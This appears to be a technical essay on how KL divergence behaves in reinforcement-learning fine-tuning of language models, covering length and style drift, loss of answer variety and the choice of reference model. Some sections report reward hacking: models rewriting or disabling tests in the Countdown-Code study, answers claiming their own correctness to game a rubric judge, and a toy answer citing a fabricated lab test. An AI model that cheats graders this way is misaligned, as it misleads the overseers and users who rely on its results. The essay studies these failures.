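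Log-ratios are also smaller when the KL budget is small, so length may explain a larger share of a smaller variation. The finding doesn't show that tight budgets make answers longer in absolute terms, and in Park and colleagues' ordinary DPO runs, a higher β gave shorter answers. But it does mean that a low KL doesn't guarantee the model learned something deeper than length. When Rafailov and colleagues added the length penalty, the win rate still fell at high KL, evidently because the model had other features that were easy to exploit. They thought the penalty might even have made the fall worse.

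### Counting style in tokens and in nats

Style is harder to isolate than length, because no single number captures it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing chat models with their original base models, which were trained only to predict text. They had the chat model write an answer by always choosing its most likely token, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text.

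Over 1,000 prompts, the base model's first choice matched the tuned model's token 77.7% of the time, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. Lin and colleagues call tokens outside the top three "shifted" and report that they made up 5% to 7% of tokens across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, slightly less than the 7.8% implied by the 92.2% figure. Most shifted tokens were greetings, connecting words, openings of lists and safety disclaimers, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here". Factual words, such as the name of a dog breed, were mostly unshifted.

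A small share of tokens can still account for most of the KL. Suppose a 200-token answer has 12 shifted tokens with a log-ratio of 3 nats each, and the other 188 tokens average 0.02. The shifted tokens then contribute 36 of about 40 nats, or 90%, despite being 6% of the tokens. Lin and colleagues counted ranks, so their percentages don't show how much of the KL came from style. They also measured KL at each position and found that it fell as the answer went on. If other models behave the same way, the toy case's constant drift overstates the KL from tokens near the end of a long answer.

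Later studies found similar words in reasoning models. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) found that the words that differed most from the original model's choices included "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", and classed the differences as mainly stylistic. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) reports that giving a model privileged information in its prompt changed the probabilities of words like "But" and "Maybe" far more than those of calculations. The experiment didn't measure KL from a reference model, so it supports the pattern only indirectly.

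Words that look like style may also affect whether the answer is correct. "Wait", for example, may be a verbal habit, or it may mark the point where the model goes back and finds its mistake. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), most of the shifted tokens organised the answer, but the resulting step-by-step layout also helped the model answer correctly more often.

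In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared 32-billion-parameter base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The base and trained models' next-token distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of token positions for one trained model and more than 98% for another. The largest differences came at the start of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Tokens at the changed positions included common function words and reasoning terms, while numerals and operators dominated the unchanged ones.

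The team then had the base model write answers but substituted the trained model's choice of token at positions where the two distributions differed strongly. For the less heavily changed model, replacing fewer than 4% of tokens, about 38 per answer, raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's own level. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's answers lowered accuracy back to around 8%. Many of the swapped tokens would have looked interchangeable to a human reader, so classifying tokens by appearance would have counted as style some of the KL from changes that improved accuracy. The team measured differences with a relative of KL that cannot exceed ln 2 per token, so these results don't give a share in nats either.

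Two other papers found more than surface changes. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to models trained on mathematics and concluded that GRPO selectively changed vocabulary relevant to mathematical and procedural reasoning, though part of its evidence is word clouds. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models judge whether an AI wrote a text. It linked a decline in this ability to post-training and traced the change partly to early layers of the network, well before those that shape the output's wording.

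Measuring style over whole answers avoids having to label individual tokens. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, measured 24 linguistic features in 17 models. Instruction tuning increased discourse and structural features, with mean increases ranging from 1,949% to 16,853%. Increases this large can add little KL. If a phrase goes from one answer in a hundred to one in five, a twentyfold rise, the KL of that feature is only 0.43 nats. If it goes to every answer, the KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and the model has also lost some variety.

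*Creative Priming* (2026) measures change by the distance between numerical representations of texts instead of by KL. Like KL, that distance rises whether a model changes what it says or how it says it. To separate style from content, the paper also tracks length, list use and the frequency of function words such as "the" and "of", which depends little on the topic. One training method, DARLING, doubled the use of lists and shifted function words most, which is evidence that much of its apparent novelty was style. The paper's own method shifted function words least.

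### The same nats under different graders

Suppose the answer to the wine-stain question grows from 100 tokens to 230 by adding an explanation of how wine binds to cotton and advice to try a dry cleaner. As in the toy case, the KL is 5.07 nats, however the grader scores the added text. If the length and added content don't affect the score, the change is harmless drift with respect to the grader. If the grader rewards the explanation as much as customers value it, the change is an improvement. If it gives more points than the extra text is worth, the change is reward hacking.

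Checking how the grader's scores vary with length, with the content held as constant as possible, can show whether the grader rewards length. Judging whether it rewards length too much requires information about true quality, which no comparison of the policy with the reference model can provide.

Singhal and colleagues' results illustrate how a grader can reward length more than people do. In the WebGPT data, people preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, yet among eight answers to the same question, the trained grader's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the team balanced the training pairs so that longer answers didn't win more often, the correlation fell to −0.13. The grader's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, so the original grader had apparently learned little besides length.

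On Stack, a grader trained on balanced pairs still had 61.9% accuracy. The model optimised against it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's 203, and beat the model trained with the standard grader in 57% of comparisons.

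## How much KL goes on giving less varied answers?

Training often concentrates a model's probability on a few answers to a prompt, so repeated attempts come out nearly alike. Researchers call this *entropy collapse*. It can add a great deal of KL without changing the grader's scores.

### Entropy as a component of KL

The *entropy* of a policy, H(P) = −Σ P(y) · ln P(y), measures its variety. It is zero if the policy always gives the same answer and ln N if it spreads its probability evenly over N answers. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL gives

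KL(P‖Q) = −Σ P(y) · ln Q(y) − H(P)

The sum on the right is the *cross-entropy*, which is high when the policy gives answers that are rare under the reference model. If the reference model gives all its answers equally often, the cross-entropy stays the same as long as the policy gives only those answers, so each nat of lost entropy adds a nat of KL.

When the reference model favors some answers over others, each nat of entropy lost no longer adds exactly one nat of KL. Suppose the reference model gives one answer half the time and fifty others 1% of the time each, for an entropy of 2.65 nats. A policy that always gives the same answer has lost all 2.65 nats, but its KL is 0.69 nats if that answer is the common one and 4.61 nats if it is one of the rare ones.

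### A verifier that passes one answer in four

Suppose the reference model gives 32 answers to a problem equally often, and a verifier (a grader that only passes or fails an answer) passes eight of them. A policy that gives only the passing answers, equally often, has a KL of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If it then gives only one of the eight, the KL rises by ln 8, or 2.08 nats, to 3.47 nats. The verifier passes every answer in both cases, so 60% of the final KL comes from a loss of variety that the verifier doesn't reward.

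| Policy | Pass rate | Entropy | KL | Visible part | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 25% | 3.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight passing answers | 100% | 2.08 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| One passing answer | 100% | 0 | 3.47 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| One passing answer (25%) and one failing answer (75%) | 25% | 0.56 | 2.90 | 0 | 2.90 |

The policy in the last row passes no more often than the reference model, yet its KL is twice that of the policy that gives all eight passing answers.

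Real answers have far more than eight passing versions, because the same solution can be worded in many ways. The visible part of the KL stays at ln 4 however many versions there are, but the hidden part can grow with the number of versions the policy stops producing.

### Why KL barely registers a lost rare answer

KL can also greatly understate a loss of variety. If training removes valid answers that together held 1% of the reference model's probability, and doesn't change the relative probabilities of the other answers, the KL is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. On a hard problem, the removed answers might have been the only correct ones. In that case, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 100 attempts falls from about 63% to zero.

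This happens because KL, in the direction used here, averages over the policy's own answers. The removed answers drop out of that average, so their loss affects KL only by making every remaining answer about 1% more likely.

Researchers call this direction, with the policy first, *reverse KL*. *Forward KL*, or KL(Q‖P), averages over the reference model's answers, including those the policy has dropped. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability for any group of answers the reference model can give goes to zero. But it grows slowly for rare answers. If the policy reduces the 1% group's probability to one in a million, forward KL is still only 0.08 nats.

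Reverse KL is much more sensitive than forward KL to answers that the policy has newly acquired. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates this with a bell curve as the reference and a policy that moves 5% of its probability to a new cluster six standard deviations away. When the rest of the policy also drifted slightly, adding the cluster raised reverse KL from 0.043 to 0.745 nats, but forward KL only from 0.043 to 0.094. Moving the cluster further away raised reverse KL with the square of the distance and barely changed forward KL. Reverse KL is therefore a reasonable way to detect a reward hack that the reference model would almost never have produced, but a poor way to detect the loss of good but unusual answers.

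### Losing variety without any pressure

In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on school mathematics problems while giving every answer the same reward, right or wrong. Each step sampled answers from the current model and made them more likely. Entropy still fell over training, though it rose at some steps. It also tended to fall when every answer received a reward of −1.

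Sampling noise is enough to explain this. If a policy has two equally likely answers and a small batch happens to contain more of one, the update moves the policy to 60/40 or 40/60. On average the probability of each answer stays at one half, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way, and KL from the starting point rises to 0.020. The next update starts from the uneven policy and adds its own noise, so the entropy losses accumulate. The theorem behind the experiment requires entropy to be a concave function of the parameters along each update, and the team used one random seed.

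Algorithms such as GRPO score each answer relative to the others in its batch, so a batch of equal scores produces no update. Huang, Yan and colleagues found that this kind of adjustment slowed the loss of entropy in ordinary training, which supports their view that noise is one cause of that loss.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to write paths between pairs of nodes in a random graph of 100 nodes, with a reward for each valid path. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs. The number of different correct paths among 100 samples then kept falling until the model produced a single path for each pair. Every path was already valid, so none of this later movement could add to the visible part of the KL. It still hurt the model, whose accuracy on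 unseen pairs declined as training continued.

### Separating accuracy from variety

Some loss of entropy is an innocent result of becoming more accurate. Writing a for accuracy and h(a) for the entropy of the pass-or-fail verdict, Huang, Yan and colleagues split the policy's entropy as follows:

H(P) = h(a) + a · H(correct answers) + (1 − a) · H(incorrect answers)

The verdict's entropy is at most 0.69 nats. In the experiments, incorrect answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, since there are more ways to be wrong. If correct answers have an entropy of 50 nats and incorrect ones 150, raising accuracy from 20% to 70% lowers the total entropy from about 130 nats to 81, even if the policy keeps every correct answer in its old proportion. The KL of this change is only 0.58 nats.

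According to Huang, Yan and colleagues, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports an approximately linear relation between entropy and accuracy. The identity implies that total entropy is almost linear in accuracy if the entropies of the correct and incorrect answers stay fixed, so this relation doesn't prove that the model is giving up variety to gain accuracy. But a shift from incorrect to correct answers can't explain why some trained models solve fewer problems than the original model when both get many attempts. That result requires a loss of variety among the correct answers.

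KL splits by verdict in the same way, into a visible part for the change in accuracy and hidden parts for the changes among correct and among incorrect answers. An ordinary KL penalty applies to all three, including the gain in accuracy that the developer wants. Huang, Yan and colleagues propose a *conditional KL* penalty that applies only to the KL among correct answers. In each batch, the algorithm subtracts the correct answers' average log-ratio from the log-ratio of each correct answer, which removes the shared part that comes from the higher pass rate. In the example with 32 answers, moving to the eight passing ones would add no penalty, and settling on one of them would add a penalty of 2.08 nats times the penalty weight.

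The team compared the two penalties by training the same small model with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. Strong ordinary penalties severely limited the rise in reward. A conditional penalty with a weight of 1 preserved the distribution of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with a weight of 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy. After 20 passes through the data, models trained without a penalty were more accurate on problems like the training set but collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder set. The conditional penalty did better on Apex 2025 than the ordinary one. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model on mathematics.

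### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

If reverse KL barely registers lost answers, penalising forward KL might keep more of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Choice of Divergence* by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. They also tried the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric measure that averages each distribution's KL from the midpoint between them. Their main measure was *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Bird is the test set for the training task, Spider contains similar queries from other domains, and the mathematics score averages six test sets with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

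| Test | Original model | GRPO, no penalty | Reverse KL | Forward KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, one answer | 42.4% | 58.5% | 60.0% | 60.4% | 62.8% |
| Bird, pass@16 | 75.0% | 67.7% | 71.8% | 71.6% | 72.4% |
| Spider, one answer | 71.0% | 73.0% | 71.0% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| Spider, pass@16 | 93.2% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Mathematics, several attempts | 60.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% |

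Without a KL penalty, the model improved greatly on Bird with one attempt but got worse with sixteen (pass@16). Reverse KL preserved pass@16 on Bird as well as forward KL did. The large differences appeared on tasks other than the training task, and on mathematics the reverse-KL model did worse than the model with no penalty.

Li and colleagues blame reverse KL itself, but their runs differ in more than the direction of the KL. In the forward-KL and JS runs, the penalty applied only to problems the original model had solved in at least six of eight attempts, and it used correct answers the team had collected from that model beforehand. The forward-KL run therefore in effect trained the model to keep producing its old correct answers, with no penalty on other problems. The choice of problems matters a lot. When the team applied the JS penalty to every problem, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%,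 above the original model, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%.

Other experiments disagree about which direction works better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because forward KL kept entropy too high. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL clearly better, but its penalty measured distance from a modified copy of the current policy instead of a fixed reference model. The paper attributes the result to that choice, since a strict match to an imperfect copy restricts the policy too much, while forward KL mainly discourages it from discarding plausible tokens.

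### Does a KL penalty preserve variety or cause its loss?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the ideal penalised policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can give. It does, but that probability can be too small for the answer ever to appear in practice. With β at 0.01, an answer that scores one point less than another has its relative probability multiplied by e^−100, or about 4 in 10^44.

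*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalised objective itself favours narrow policies under two common conditions, equal scores for all correct answers and a weak penalty. The policy that maximises this objective keeps equally scored answers in their reference proportions, so if the reference model gives one correct solution 100 times as often as another, that policy does too, whatever the penalty weight β. If the scores differ, a weak penalty lets small differences in score outweigh large differences in reference probability. With β at 0.01, an advantage of 0.046 points is enough to offset being 100 times less likely under the reference model.

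Switching to forward KL doesn't remove the problem with equal scores. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and Huang, Yan and colleagues both show that the optimal policy then multiplies each answer's reference probability by β/(λ − score), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, so answers with equal scores again keep their relative frequencies. Any advantage of forward KL among equally correct answers must come from the way training approaches the optimum, or from the kind of rehearsal that Li and colleagues used.

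Much of this disagreement is about what counts as variety. In the example with 32 answers, the ideal policy keeps all eight passing ones, so a pass-or-fail grader doesn't by itself force collapse. But GX-Chen and colleagues want the policy to give substantial probability to all high-scoring answers, including those that were rare to begin with. Imbalance already in the reference model adds nothing to KL if the policy keeps it, while correcting it moves the policy further from that model. GX-Chen and colleagues correct it by rescaling the rewards so that the optimal policy covers more of the good answers, and they report that this works with either direction of KL.

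Wang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. With heavier KL penalties, their path-finding model produced more distinct correct paths but had lower training accuracy. They conclude that a penalty protects variety when the original model is reasonably capable. If that model rarely chooses a valid next step, the penalty also prevents training from making that step common.

The way training reaches the optimum can cause further narrowing. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the average score, with no penalty. Write p(i) for the probability of outcome i and A(i) for its score minus the current average. Then

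rate of change of ln [ p(i)/p(j) ] = p(i) · A(i) − p(j) · A(j)

Suppose two outcomes pass with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and everything else fails. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average score is 0.5, so both passing outcomes have an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the more common outcome becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both score the same. This drift stops if every outcome passes, because all the advantages are then zero, but sampling noise can still reduce variety.

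Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with four equally good regions. The model trained with GRPO concentrated on one region despite an explicit entropy bonus. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the batch led the model to cover all four. They think a KL penalty opposes collapse but needs careful tuning. On this view, collapse comes from the objective without the penalty, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the optimum of the penalised objective.

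Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, looked for the same narrowing in problem-solving methods. They defined a *strategy* as a group of answers that training updates tend to strengthen or weaken together, and found that these groups largely matched recognisable solution methods. They then trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with a KL or JS penalty. Under all five recipes, accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly.

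On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% with GRPO alone, 43.3% with an added KL penalty and 40.0% with a JS penalty. The team's own method scored 56.7%. It prompts the model with four solution methods for each problem and penalises uneven growth among them. GRPO with the prompting alone still scored 43.3%, so the gain seems to come from the penalty on uneven growth.

Huang, Xu and Li also prove that no fixed KL or JS penalty prevents concentration on one strategy if the reward gap between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to β. The theorem treats each strategy as a single option with a fixed reward, and this assumption greatly affects the result. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often, one correct 90% of the time and the other 80%. If training can only make a whole method more or less common, the ideal ratio between them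 at β = 0.01 is about 22,000 to 1. If it can favour the correct uses of each method separately, the ideal ratio is 9 to 8. Real training probably falls between these cases. Some developers try to sustain entropy by replacing the reference model during training.

A KL penalty also discourages some kinds of narrowing more than others. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training in which the model's own majority answer replaces a verifier. It proves that collapsing the reasoning text adds KL at least in proportion to the text's length, assuming that the collapse changes a constant fraction of the tokens. Settling on one final answer can add much less KL. If the reference model gives that answer one time in a hundred, always giving it adds only 4.6 nats, plus the KL from any changes to the reasoning needed to reach it.

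Lambert makes a different case for reverse KL, arguing that it helps a model retain what it learned in earlier training. Lambert describes a simulation in which supervised training, which minimises forward KL from its example answers, caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, contrary to what one might expect. Forward KL stretched the policy to cover the new task and pulled probability away from old knowledge, while reverse KL moved only the part of the policy that was already close to the new task. Reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty can still lose old abilities, as the mathematics scores of Li and colleagues' database models show. Keeping old skills is also separate from keeping several solutions to one problem, and a single KL figure doesn't show whether a model has done either.

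## How does the number change between a base model and a supervised model as reference?

A developer can measure the same policy's KL divergence from more than one earlier model, usually the base model and the supervised model trained from it. The two measurements can differ by a factor of ten, and they can rank policies in opposite orders.

### Converting one reading into the other

Write B(y) for the probability that the base model gives answer y, and S(y) for the probability that the supervised model gives it. The ratio P(y)/B(y) equals P(y)/S(y) times S(y)/B(y). Taking logarithms and averaging over the policy's answers gives

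KL(P‖B) = KL(P‖S) + Σ P(y) · ln [ S(y) / B(y) ]

The last term measures how much more likely supervised training had made the answers that the policy now gives. The average is over the policy's answers, but the ratio compares two other models, so the term isn't a KL divergence and can be positive or negative. It equals KL(S‖B), which is positive, if the policy is still identical to the supervised model, and −KL(B‖S), which is negative, if later training has returned the policy all the way to the base model.

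Suppose the wine-stain question has three possible answers. The plain answer recommends cold water and salt in one sentence, the formatted answer gives the same advice under headings, and the hacking answer cites a laboratory test that never took place.

| Model | Plain | Formatted | Hacking | KL from supervised model | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.771 | 0 |
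| Supervised model | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.820 |
| Optimised policy | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.145 | 1.758 |
| Policy that returns to plain answers | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.675 | 0.147 |

The optimised policy gives the hacking answer ten times as often as the supervised model does, yet it is closer to the base model, at 1.76 nats against 1.82. Training against the grader moved nine percentage points of probability from the formatted answer to the hacking one, which added 0.145 nats of KL from the supervised model. But supervised training had made the formatted answer about ten times as likely as it was under the base model, a log-ratio of 2.29, and had not changed the probability of the hacking answer. The shift therefore lowered the last term of the conversion by 0.09 × 2.29, or 0.206 nats, which is more than the 0.145 it added.

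The policy in the last row hacks just as often. Because it has mostly gone back to plain answers, it is 1.68 nats from the supervised model and 0.15 from the base model, almost the reverse of the optimised policy's distances.

The choice of reference also changes which answers a KL penalty favours. By the conversion formula, penalising KL from the base model is the same as penalising KL from the supervised model and also deducting β · ln [S(y)/B(y)] points from each answer's score. With β at 0.1, the formatted answer loses 0.23 points, the plain answer gains 0.22 and the hacking answer's score stays the same. In this example, using the base model as the reference instead of the supervised model raises the hack's score relative to the formatted answer's.

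### Why the distances do not add up

The KLs of the two training stages add up to the policy's KL from the base model only if the last term of the conversion equals KL(S‖B). In the table, the KL is 1.82 nats for the supervised model from the base model and 0.145 for the policy from the supervised model. These sum to 1.96, but the policy's KL from the base model is 1.76.

The KL from the base model to the policy can also exceed the sum of the KLs for the two training stages. Suppose a base model passes a verifier on 10% of attempts, the supervised model on 50% and the policy on 90%, and nothing else changes. The first stage has a KL of 0.51 nats and the second 0.37, but the KL from the base model to the policy is 1.76 nats, twice their sum. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

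Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove a more extreme version with a coin. A trusted person's coin never lands heads. The reference model imitates this person slightly wrongly, with a coin that lands heads one time in a hundred, and the policy uses the same coin. The policy's KL from the reference model is zero, and the trusted person's KL from the reference model is only 0.01 nats. But the policy's KL from the trusted person is infinite, because the policy's coin sometimes lands heads and the trusted person's never does. The proof works however small the first two KLs have to be.

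The coin example matters because supervised training usually imitates people. At best, it makes KL(person‖supervised model) small, and a penalty then keeps KL(policy‖supervised model) small. Neither limits how far the policy is from the people. Cohen and colleagues argue that a cautious imitator in an unfamiliar situation must give some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. They argue that optimisation can then increase that probability. Their theory concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, but they also report some supporting evidence from a fine-tuned language model. In the theory, more demonstrations help very little, because the KL budget that would prevent the problem grows extremely slowly with the amount of data.

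### What each reference measures

KL from the base model reflects every change made since pretraining, and many of those changes have nothing to do with a grader. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops. A policy that has learned to answer and stop will be far from the base model before anyone optimises it against a grader.

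How much the number changes depends on the supervised method. *PriFT* (2026) proposes a method that uses the base model's probabilities to guide supervised training, which produced a substantially smaller KL from the base model than DFT, another supervised method. Two developers could therefore apply the same pressure to the same grader but report different KL from the base model because they used different supervised methods.

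KL from the supervised model leaves this preparation out. It measures the change since optimisation against the grader began, provided that the grader played no part in supervised training. That condition often fails because developers commonly generate example answers with a stronger model and keep only those that pass a verifier, which is already selection by the grader. In the example where pass rates rise from 10% to 50% to 90%, if the supervised stage got its improvement by training on filtered answers, the grader would have shaped the whole change of 1.76 nats, but KL from the supervised model would be only 0.37 nats.

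Neither KL value replaces the other, and a developer can get both from one set of sampled answers by also computing their probabilities under the second reference model. A frozen reference model needs only forward passes, although *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) warns that these can still take a lot of compute at scale.

### Which reference published recipes use

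Like Lambert, *Performance Foundations* gives the supervised model as the typical reference. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, trace this convention through InstructGPT and Claude. They also describe a second convention, in which the reference is a distilled model, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one's answers. They complain that researchers have paid much more attention to how to penalise distance than to which model to measure it from. When developers train a base model directly against a grader, with no supervised stage, the base model is the natural reference and no conversion is needed.

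The recipe in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) used a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as its reference. The team trained in stages, and in one second-stage experiment it started from the first stage's checkpoint but still measured KL from the distilled model. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the policy moved back towards the distilled model, KL fell rapidly towards zero, and the score on the 2024 AIME hardly improved. The team then dropped the penalty for all its released models. The fall in KL reflected the choice of reference, since KL measured from the first-stage checkpoint would have started at zero and risen during the same movement.

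DeepSeek had trained that distilled model on answers from R1, which had gone through reinforcement learning. The distilled model's KL from itself is zero, but R1's graders partly shaped its behaviour. Lambert notes that much fine-tuning for applications now starts from "Instruct" or "Thinking" models that have already gone through substantial post-training. KL measured from such a model leaves out most of the optimisation, which took place earlier.

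This is a problem for experiments on reward hacking. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses two older models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, because they come from the last generation before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a standard part of training. In a newer model, hacking left over from earlier optimisation could interact with the hacking under study or mask it. The older models avoid that confound, but they may still show the effects of earlier training on human preferences.

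### A flaw that the reference already has

KL charges for a change in how often something happens, so a flaw that is common in the reference model costs almost nothing to amplify. If the share of flawed answers rises from q to p, the KL is at least

p · ln (p/q) + (1 − p) · ln [ (1 − p)/(1 − q) ]

and it is exactly this if nothing else changes. Suppose the flaw ends up in 90% of the policy's answers.

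| Share of flawed answers in the reference model | Minimum KL to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 12.1 |
| 1% | 3.82 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0 |

All five policies mislead the same number of customers. A developer who sees a KL of 0.04 nats might conclude that training had led to little exploitation of the grader's weakness, even though the supervised model was already exploiting most of it when that training began.

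*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a supervised model can acquire such a flaw. In its arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by rewriting the test or changing the problem. The grader only checks whether the test passes, while a separate calculation, not used in training, shows whether the solution is right.

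When the team trained eight instruction-tuned models directly against this grader, only two learned to cheat. The team then gave the others supervised training on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several learned to within 100 steps. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a cheating rate of 96% when it always chose its most likely token and 85% when it sampled normally. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and some smaller models stayed below 20%. When the team removed the cheating solutions before the supervised stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

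Khalifa and colleagues don't give KL figures for this, but the formula suggests how much the contamination could reduce the KL needed. If supervised training left a model cheating on 1.2% of attempts, the same share as in its data, raising that rate to 85% would need at least 3.3 nats. A model that started at one in a million would need at least 11.3. The contaminated model could therefore reach a high rate of cheating under a KL limit that would prevent a clean model from doing so.

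The kind of cheating also appears to have come from the supervised stage. The contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the target number. The two models differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive. A better-controlled experiment held the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Three small models started to cheat later with 5% cheating examples than with 10% or 20%.

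Honest example answers can still teach a model what the grader rewards. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two ways of preparing a model for training against a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks. One version learned from answers that a teacher model wrote to satisfy the rubric. The other used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's token probabilities. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first version's answers and 1.7% of the second's for references to the rubric or claims about their own correctness and completeness.

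The same judge then regraded the flagged answers with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The first version's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. KL measured from each version's own starting point would be zero at the start of both runs, so it would leave out this difference in preparation.

### Good behaviour that the reference lacks

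By the same arithmetic, learning a good behaviour adds more KL if the reference model rarely shows it. Raising the frequency of a useful kind of answer to 10% adds at least 0.02 nats if the reference model already gives it 5% of the time, but at least 1.06 nats if it gives it one time in a million. A higher KL may therefore mean only that the reference model rarely showed a useful behaviour.

Cha and Cho see this as a reason not to use distilled models as references, since distillation tends to discard rare behaviour. In a simulation with known clusters of behaviour and in the SmolLM2 family of small language models, they found that optimising a broad model and then distilling it gave higher reward than distilling first. They explain that the distilled model seldom produces the missing behaviour, so training rarely has a chance to reinforce it, and that the penalty is large when the model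 does produce it.

The size of the second obstacle depends on the penalty weight. If an answer's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten, the log-ratio is 11.5 nats. The penalty is then 1.15 points with β at 0.1, but about 0.01 points with the Skywork team's β of 0.001. Cha and Cho's calculation makes the penalty infinite only in the limit of zero probability, and they acknowledge that real models rarely reach it. Their experiment changed both the starting model and the reference, so it doesn't separate the two obstacles.

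*GIFT* (2026) raises the same concern about ordinary supervised training. If that stage has already collapsed the variety of the model's outputs, penalizing KL from the resulting model discourages almost any exploration. A weak reference can limit a policy outside language models too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used poorly performing reference policies in simulated tasks such as insulin dosing and traffic control. Keeping the trained policy close to such a reference did worse than using the reference to find and correct errors in the score.

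None of these comparisons measures the same finished policy against two references. Cha and Cho, for instance, trained a separate policy for each reference. Measuring each policy's KL divergence from both its base model and its supervised model would show how often real runs swap order, as they do in the three-answer example, but no work from 2025 or 2026 appears to report this measurement.

### Several references at once

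A developer who can't choose might penalise KL from several models together. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that this amounts to using one new reference. Let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be the reference models, with positive weights α₁, α₂ and so on that add up to one. Then

Σ αᵢ · KL(P‖Qᵢ) = KL(P‖G) − ln F

where G(y) is the product of the probabilities Qᵢ(y), each raised to the power αᵢ, divided by F so that the results add up to one. G is a normalised geometric mean of the references. An answer that any one of them rules out has zero probability under G, however likely the others make it. With the penalty in the opposite direction, forward KL, the combined reference is an ordinary weighted average, which keeps every answer that any of the models can give.

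The term −ln F depends only on how much the reference models differ, so no policy can reduce it. With equal weights on the base and supervised models from the three-answer example, the optimised policy has a combined KL of 0.95 nats, of which this term accounts for 0.52.

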